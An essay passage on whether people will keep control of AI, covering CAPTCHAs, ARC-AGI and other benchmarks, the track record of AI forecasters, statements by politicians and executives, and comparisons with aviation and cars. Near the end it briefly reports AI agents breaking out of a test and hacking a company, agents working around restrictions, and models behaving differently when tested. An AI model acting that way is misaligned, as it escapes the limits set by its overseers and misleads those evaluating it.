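A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a computer can create and grade, that most people can solve, and that current programs cannot. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name in 2000, and websites soon used the puzzles, typically distorted letters, to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), which set out the theory, von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford argued that people would gain whether or not a puzzle lasted. A puzzle that programs could not solve would keep them out, and anyone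 who wrote a program to solve it would have made progress in AI.

In the same year, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that could read one simple kind of CAPTCHA 92 per cent of the time. Designers made the letters harder for programs to read, but this also made them harder for people. By 2013 Goodfellow and colleagues at Google had built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs, and it also solved the hardest of Google's own distorted-text puzzles with 99.8 per cent accuracy.

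Searles and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles. On distorted text, people were right 50 to 84 per cent of the time and took 9 to 15 seconds, whereas published attacks had reached 99.8 per cent accuracy in under a second. A year later, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their program could pass all of Google's picture puzzles, which ask users to pick out things like traffic lights or crossings. The program needed about as many puzzles as a person to get through.

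CAPTCHAs are unusual because website owners used a human ability directly to control who entered their sites. This worked only while programs lacked the ability. Many owners now rely more on other evidence, such as a visitor's cookies and browsing history. They still have some control, but it no longer depends on people outperforming machines.

### Benchmarks for general ability

#### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as a measure of how well a system generalises from a few examples to novel tasks. Every puzzle had a new rule, so the puzzles were hard for early language models, which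 mostly reused patterns from their training data.

The first ARC tasks remained hard for machines for five years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent on them, or 87.5 per cent with much more computing power. Chollet's team released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25 per cent, and that three other teams passed the 85 per cent target.

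*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard with a freely available language model and no internet connection. Several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to a single discovery.

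ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When it appeared, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to the news site The Decoder. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

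The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and stores its work between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote, while the other also kept the model's earlier reasoning. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one is a better measure of what a machine can do when its owner sets it up well.

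A poor setup can also make a machine look weaker than it is, so a low score doesn't prove that the machine lacks an ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol finished all six with the new settings.

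By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent using its developer's harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, at 81.2 per cent.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, in subjects from mathematics to classics. Its creators hoped it would be the last broad academic exam with fixed answers needed to test AI, but did not expect it to be the last test of any kind.

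Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) included only questions that leading models had already failed, so low scores at the start were guaranteed. The best early scores were around 9 per cent, but by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 per cent without tools. A perfect score may not be desirable, because FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology questions it checked. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) now compares models on a benchmark called HLE-Diamond, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

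#### The Remote Labor Index

The same two organisations took a different approach in the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and gave AI agents the same instructions and files. Human judges then decided whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

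The best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so agents still fail most of the projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

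### Are the tests falling faster?

| Test | Introduced | What beat it | When | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted-text CAPTCHAs | 2000 | 99.8 per cent on Google's hardest version | 2013 | About 13 years |
| Arimaa | 2002 | A match win over three strong players | April 2015 | About 12 years |
| Havannah bet | 2002 | One or more wins in ten games | October 2012 | 10 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 87.5 per cent, with heavy computing | December 2024 | 5 years |
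| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 85 per cent within the competition's limits | By December 2026 | At most 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9 per cent, with OpenAI's harness | September 2026 | 5 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | No agreed pass mark | – | – |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Agents still fail most projects | – | 13 months so far |

The apparent drop in lifetimes in the table, from a decade or more to a few months, is partly an illusion. A test introduced in October 2025 can count as beaten only if it lasted less than about 14 months, so recent tests that will last for decades are missing from the record of beaten tests. People also remember a test better when a famous machine beats it. Few people have heard of Octi, a 1999 board game whose designer lost to a program on a small board in 2001 but not on the full board.

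How long a task resists machines also depends on how much effort people put into solving it. Fotland stopped working on Arimaa after 2005, yet his program kept winning the computer championship until 2008, which suggests that it faced little strong competition. By contrast, 8,466 teams entered the two ARC competitions in 2026. ARC-AGI-1 was beaten only six months after its organisers announced a large prize in June 2024, so the five years it lasted may partly reflect a lack of interest.

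The ARC series is still decent evidence that machines are beating new tests sooner. The same group designed all three tests, each time targeting something that machines of the time did badly, and the comparison doesn't omit any ARC test that machines have failed to beat. The trend is weaker if only results from the standard harness count, because machines have not quite beaten ARC-AGI-3 under it.

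METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found a similar trend by another method. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

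Test designers struggle to keep up because their costs rise in proportion to the length of the tasks, while the time they gain rises only with its logarithm. As a rough calculation, if the trend continues, making a test's tasks *k* times as long postpones the same success rate by 3.6 × log₂ *k* months, so tasks ten times as long delay it by only about a year. But if a 27-hour task is made ten times as long, a person who tries it to establish the human standard will need 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

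### Does inventing the next test count as keeping pace?

Defenders of the ingenuity claim can answer that people have always found another test. Chollet's organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027 to measure whether machines can create new ideas. This fits the weaker claim that at any time there will be some task machines cannot yet do, and nothing in the table refutes that claim. New tests are also useful because people supervising a machine need to know where it is likely to fail.

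Some remaining tasks are simple for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently on a group of closely related questions, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will answer four independent questions correctly only about 89 per cent of the time. The models' unreliability matters a great deal to anyone delegating work, but it doesn't support the reserved-ability argument, because the models can usually do the tasks.

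A new test can reveal a gap in machines' abilities without giving anybody power over how quickly it closes, so inventing one is not enough to count as success. ARC Prize showed in March 2026 that machines were bad at unfamiliar games, but it had no say over what OpenAI would release in September. A test helps people keep control only if somebody acts on the result, for example by holding back a model that passes a certain level until better safeguards are ready. The test must also measure something relevant to control, and neither Arimaa nor coloured grids do so directly.

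Publishing a test can help to close the gap. The Decoder argued that the ARC puzzles sped up progress because companies optimise for a clear target with prize money attached. Test designers have wanted this. Syed hoped Arimaa would inspire new AI research, and von Ahn and colleagues counted a broken CAPTCHA as progress. Their ingenuity helped to improve machines as well as to find what machines could not do, so a new test is poor evidence that people are keeping ahead.

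Designers can also release new tests too late. If one accepts the score with OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 by 3 September 2026. The next test in the series will not appear before January 2027, so by that score the series will have gone at least four months without a test that separates the best machine from people.

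## How accurate were forecasters on both sides?

People who were sure machines would never match some human ability have a poor record, but this counts against them only if other forecasters did better. Many who expected machines to advance quickly were also badly wrong. Researchers have since measured the accuracy of AI forecasts in general, though nearly all of these forecasts concern capability rather than control.

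### Forecasts that ran too fast

Around 1950 Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, spoke at a management dinner in Manhattan where Wiener was the guest of honour. According to Time, Gulick said that the new machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than 100 workers, and 16.5 per cent of white-collar staff. He estimated that they would replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years. American factories employed more people in 1960 than in 1950. This doesn't strictly refute Gulick, since replaced workers may have found other factory jobs, but losses on the scale he expected would probably have shown up in the employment figures.

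An executive of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, told the same audience that people accept new tools gradually. He sounds wiser now, but he gave no number or date, so hardly any outcome could have proved him wrong.

Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), two years before the deadline for his chess forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not by 1985, and they still cannot in 2026, when AI agents are unable to do most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Employers' slowness to buy machines could explain why Gulick was wrong, but it cannot explain Simon's error, because his forecast was about what machines would be capable of.

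Other people interested in computing were more cautious. In 1972 Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most of them expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), and 50 years later it had not arrived. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of published forecasts, has only six from before 1980, about a tenth of the number of people Michie polled. Those six probably gave systematically shorter times than later forecasts did. Early researchers' reputation for wild optimism therefore comes largely from a few who volunteered a date. AI Impacts also found that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

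### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. It reduced each to a single year and found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions it classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. One popular explanation is that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem important but falls too late to embarrass them during their career. Another popular theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against it.

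Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Several people, including the statistician I. J. Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

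Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictors' line of work. The first group in the table worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
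| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Others | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |

The groups differ, but that doesn't show that any of them is accurate. People who already believe AGI is close are probably more likely to choose a career working on it.

Forecasts of human-level AI are also likely to be poor because experts learn to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. Armstrong and Sotala added that people are much better at estimating how long steady work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. As an example, they said that nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved.

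### How to score a probability

A forecast that gives a probability is harder to mark right or wrong than a flat prediction. The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

(*f* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 2 per cent chance scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 if it happens, which is close to the worst possible score of 1. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0004. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

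The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they really believe. If they believe the probability is *p* but say *f*, their expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *f* = *p*. They gain nothing, on average, by exaggerating or by hedging.

Events forecast at 2 per cent should happen about once in 50 times, so a single bad score does not show that the forecast was foolish. If a forecaster says 2 per cent on 50 questions and one of the events happens, the average score is 0.0196, which is excellent. A fair test therefore needs many questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same cause.

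Saying that something will never happen gives it a probability of zero. If it then happens, the Brier score is 1, barely worse than the 0.9604 for a forecast of 2 per cent. The logarithmic score, which is also a proper score, is −ln *f* when an event given probability *f* happens. That is about 3.9 for a forecast of 2 per cent and infinite for a forecast of zero. The logarithmic score is arguably better for claims about what machines will never do, because it penalises a mistaken "never" much more than a mistaken "very unlikely".

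### What AI researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 when AI would be able to do 32 particular tasks. The researchers expected that in about 17.6 years a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey, but it had trained on far more games than that. By the survey's estimate, Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million against itself. Even AlphaGo Zero, with its 4.9 million games, did not meet the condition. The forecast therefore can't count as a failure to foresee AlphaGo.

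In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible by early 2023, whereas the forecasts implied about 9. Some of the judgements were debatable, and Levermore thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.19 (lower is better). Lengthening or shortening every forecast timeline by a factor of 1.5 would have raised the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

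This result is respectable but not brilliant. A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would become feasible could have scored about 0.215 by giving each a 31 per cent chance. Despite the good total, the forecasts erred in both directions. AI progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The researchers had expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in 5.6 years.

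Later surveys did worse. According to a summary of Alexander's *Through a glass darkly* (2023), respondents to the 2022 survey often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. The estimates also shifted suddenly. The 2016 survey estimated an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and the 2022 survey put the date at 2060. A year later, a survey of 2,778 researchers put it at 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

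Even that date depends heavily on the wording. When the survey asked about all *occupations* rather than all *tasks*, the answer was 2116. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of machines mastering every task 17 years away, but those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A critic can therefore make the same experts' forecasts look too early or too late by choosing which answer to quote.

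The clearest error was in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers thought it would take 27 years, until about 2050, for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a prize of $1 million. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the median answer from over 1,000 researchers was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Even allowing for Alpöge's guidance in that proof, the forecast dates were more than twenty years too late.

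### Tournaments and expert panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on the threats, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

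One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. Their Brier scores would be about 0.95 and 0.84. Across this question and three about language benchmarks, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

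The same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four of these misses, so they are not independent. General caution about technology cannot explain them, because the same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

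Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the evidence does not show that the median beat that rule.

More recent forecasts have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel, whose expert forecasts appear in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The table gives median forecasts.

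| Subject and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2 per cent | about 0.6 per cent |
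| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming), end of 2030 | 33 per cent | 33 per cent soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80 per cent of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The forecasters for 2025 predicted benchmark results well, but they were an unusual group. The organisers recruited most of them through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of the forecasters expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. They also had to predict only a year ahead, yet they still underestimated revenue by nearly half.

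Todd reviewed forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. One of Todd's own formal forecasts was that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

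### Which forecasts people remember

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. By September 2026 the website had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, all because AI had advanced more slowly than predicted. One of the four was Elon Musk's prediction in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The only forecast that came true was the Olympiad gold medal. But the site collects the loudest public predictions, and bold claims attract more attention than moderate ones.

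The scholarly literature has a similar bias. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five cases, including Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Famous predictions are useful for learning how people reason about AI, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often people are right, since some predictions are famous because they were wrong.

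Claims without a date distort the record differently. A claim that machines will never do something is settled only when a machine does it, so a list of settled "never" claims will contain only failures, however sensible the people who made them were.

A fairer method is to break "never" into separate forecasts with deadlines. For chess, we can start in November 1957, when Simon made his prediction, and ask every ten years whether a computer will beat the world champion within the next ten. The answer is no the first three times and yes the fourth. A sceptic who says 0 per cent every time scores 0, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.25. An optimist who says 100 per cent every time averages 0.75. Someone who says 25 per cent every time does best, with about 0.19.

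By this measure the chess sceptics did much better than the optimists, even though their claim was false. They were also certain up to the decade in which they were wrong. That one error could matter more than their three successes to somebody deciding how to prepare for a dangerous machine.

### Did the errors change direction?

Forecasters made errors in both directions before and after about 2000. In the earlier period, Gulick and Simon expected too much of AI, and de Groot and Dreyfus expected too little of chess programs in the 1960s. The Olympiad and Millennium forecasts have since underestimated AI, but Musk and the researchers who answered the question about laundry expected too much of it.

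Much of the apparent reversal comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. The best-known early forecasts are public statements that people volunteered, while most of the recent evidence comes from surveys and tournaments. The change is much smaller within each kind. Most of Michie's survey respondents in 1972 expected human-level AI to take at least 50 years, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 45 years for a somewhat more demanding standard. Simon in 1965 and Musk in 2024 both made public predictions that were too early.

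Since about 2022, however, panels of careful forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low on questions about language, programming and mathematics. Todd gives a plausible reason for the errors of early 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, nobody knew whether the faster rate would last, and many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. The Go programmers of 2014 made a similar mistake when they assumed that a recent slowdown would continue. The next error may not be in the same direction, because a trend that has held for two years can stop.

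These errors are a problem for the pace argument, because people who build safeguards for machines they expect in 2050 will be unprepared if the machines arrive in 2026. Forecasts that are too early waste effort and damage credibility, but they leave time to correct the mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament provides a rough test of whether accurate forecasters can help settle if people will keep control. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The accurate forecasters disagreed with one another about the long-term risks, so their record gives little help in deciding whose view of those risks to trust.

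## How is the claim used in AI policy today?

Politicians and company heads have had to take positions on whether people will control AI while forecasters still disagree. Several have offered reassurances similar to Samuel's. Others say that people *must* stay in control, which is a different claim because someone can make it while fearing that people will fail.

### Statements from 2016 to 2024

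In October 2016 Wired published a conversation between President Barack Obama and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito thought general AI would need one or two dozen breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama joked that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", ready to pull it out of the wall. The joke was not a statement of policy, but many people seriously hold the same view. It doesn't address Wiener's objection that an operator would lack the information to know when to pull the cord. There may also be no single cord, because a company can run copies of a model in many data centres, and if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), strangers can run copies too.

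The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a more serious case in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described AI as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". This is the designer argument, but it assumes its conclusion, that people control AI. Andreessen also argued that AI has no goals or wants because it is not alive, which is a reserved-ability argument about motives. But a machine can do harm without wanting anything, as Wiener's bottle factory does when it ruins its owner.

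Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered an actual design. He thought language models were hard to make safe and proposed to replace them with what he called objective-driven AI. Such a system would predict the result of each possible plan, score the result against its task, and reject any plan whose predicted result broke a guardrail. In symbols, it would choose the plan *a* that minimises

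*T*(*s*(*a*)), subject to *G*(*s*(*a*)) ≤ 0,

where *s*(*a*) is the predicted result, *T* measures how far that result falls short of the task, and *G* is positive when the result breaks a guardrail. Engineers would build in the guardrails, and training could not alter them.

LeCun's proposal improves on the older designer argument because the makers limit what the machine may do without having to know everything it will do. But the guardrail applies to the results the system predicts, so the system could still cause harm if it predicted wrongly or if the engineers had not found a way to score that kind of harm. The leading companies have also kept building language models, so the design offers little reassurance about the systems people use now.

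In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try within four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and aligning it means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI set aside a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and then use many copies of it to work on aligning stronger systems. OpenAI admitted in the announcement that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligent system and that success was not guaranteed.

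This was an unusually good version of the pace argument, with a deadline, a budget and a method. It also drew on the partnership argument, since people would use machines to keep up with machines. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is closer to Gerrie's diagnosis than to Homer-Dixon's, because the researchers had ideas but, by Leike's account, lacked the means to try them.

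### The president and the chipmaker

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump responded to calls for slower AI development. He wrote that AI "taking over the World" and "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference. Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

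Trump's position does not fit any of the four arguments well, because he makes no claim about what machines cannot do or how fast safeguards will improve. It resembles the pace argument but relies on one person's judgement instead of everybody's. The position has some merit, since a government can stop a company. Trump said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and ABC News notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. But a president can act only on what somebody has noticed and reported. The assurance may also not outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, because the next president may be neither strong nor smart.

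By November he had softened. Early that month Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". In these remarks he no longer treated the danger as invented, but he did not say what he would do if an effective safeguard meant losing the country's lead.

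Huang has been more consistent. In an interview broadcast on CBS in September, he said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Hong (2026) summarises his reasoning in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Huang accepts that safety concerns are legitimate but sees safety mainly as an engineering problem, and thinks companies should spend more of their engineers' time on it. He thinks governments should hold companies to existing law before writing new rules. He wants the industry to go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". In October he told Fortune that AI was "completely in our control" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*).

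This is the pace argument, and Huang gives it some content by saying what the engineers should build. His figure of 0 per cent adds nothing to it. Huang objected that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse was "not grounded on science". He has a point, and Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself told CNN such numbers amount to a "wild guess". But if there isn't enough evidence to support 10 per cent, it is hard to see how there could be enough to support zero. Nobody could collect on a bet against Huang's forecast, either. If 2030 passes safely, as it very probably will even on Hinton's numbers, that will not establish that AI was completely under control, because people can lose control of a machine without the world ending.

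Huang also said that the pessimists' track record was "literally horrible". Forecasters have made many bad predictions about AI progress, but they have underestimated it as well as overestimated it. Most warnings of catastrophe have either no date or one that is still in the future.

### Are AI systems like aircraft, cars or web browsers?

People who expect control to last often point to a dangerous technology that became safe. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI businesses, made this argument about aircraft in August 2026. InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of a podcast interview, reports him as saying that nobody controls an aircraft perfectly, partly because of the wind. Early crashes killed people, but engineers learned from them and flying became much safer. He expected the same of AI, whose outputs are partly random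 and whose failures have already done some real harm. He thinks developers of complex systems usually add capabilities step by step and improve their control along the way.

Ng argued only that loss of control is not inevitable, and the analogy with aviation supports that. Whether it supports a stronger conclusion depends on how people in aviation came to learn from accidents.

In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner in passenger service, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of modifications, and resumed flights in March without having found the cause. Another Comet broke up two weeks later. Investigators then put a whole aircraft in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers everywhere changed their designs.

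Several things made this possible. The accidents were terrible but limited, so other people survived to investigate them. The navy could recover the wreckage from the seabed, and authorities could ground every aircraft of the type. The physics of metal fatigue also doesn't change, so a fix that works once will keep working.

AI developers have some of these advantages in a stronger form. They can keep a complete record of what an agent did, rerun the same model in the same situation thousands of times at little cost, and send a fix to every copy they host within hours. The failures so far have been recoverable, including one in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the people most worried about AI, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he calls current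 models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

AI also lacks other conditions that helped aviation learn from accidents. Once a model's weights are on strangers' computers, nobody can withdraw it the way regulators ground an aircraft. An agent trained to finish a task may find a way around a restriction, and some models behave differently when they detect a test, whereas wind does not change in response to a pilot's corrections. Most seriously, an accident with a sufficiently capable system might do so much damage that people could no longer act on its lessons.

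Safety also depends on how many accidents are investigated before the next generation of machines arrives. Suppose that each investigation removes 20 per cent of the remaining risk, and that each new generation adds 25 per cent. With one investigation per generation the risk stays level, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. With two it falls by a fifth each generation, and with none it rises by a quarter. Aircraft makers usually leave many years between generations, while AI companies now leave months. AI companies could still learn enough in that time, because AI incidents are also frequent and quicker to investigate, but aviation's good record is little evidence of how much they will learn per generation.

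LeCun had used aircraft to make a different point in May 2024, when he compared worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people to worrying in 1925 about how to control long-distance passenger jets. On this view, people cannot make a machine safe before they know how it will work. The objection was reasonable while AI was primitive, and Amodei agrees with it about the past. He writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because people could not have learned much about the danger from the weak models of the time. But the objection weakens as the machines arrive, and once they have arrived it does not justify delaying work on how to control them.

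Aviation has also had little practice with machines that make their own decisions. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) notes that people have long made the important decisions in flying while machines helped to carry them out, and that air taxis without a pilot on board are only now beginning to change this. The exceptions are discouraging. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had not told the pilots of the first aircraft that the software existed. They could have switched it off, but they did not work out in time what was happening. Regulators then grounded the type and Boeing rewrote the software, so the industry still learned from its accidents, but only later passengers benefited.

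#### Cars

Huang prefers to compare AI to cars. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, Hong (2026) summarises his view that the technology can become safer as it advances. The safety record of cars supports him. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 1.4 a century later, while cars became far faster.

But much of the improvement in car safety came from laws, road engineers and campaigns against drunk driving, some of it over the industry's objections. Carmakers had good seat belts by 1959, but American law did not require them in new cars until 1968. Huang told a G20 event that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave alone the "hypothetical, theoretical" kind. Governments treated cars this way, and acted only after crashes were killing tens of thousands of people a year. They could act slowly because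 car crashes never threatened their ability to pass laws.

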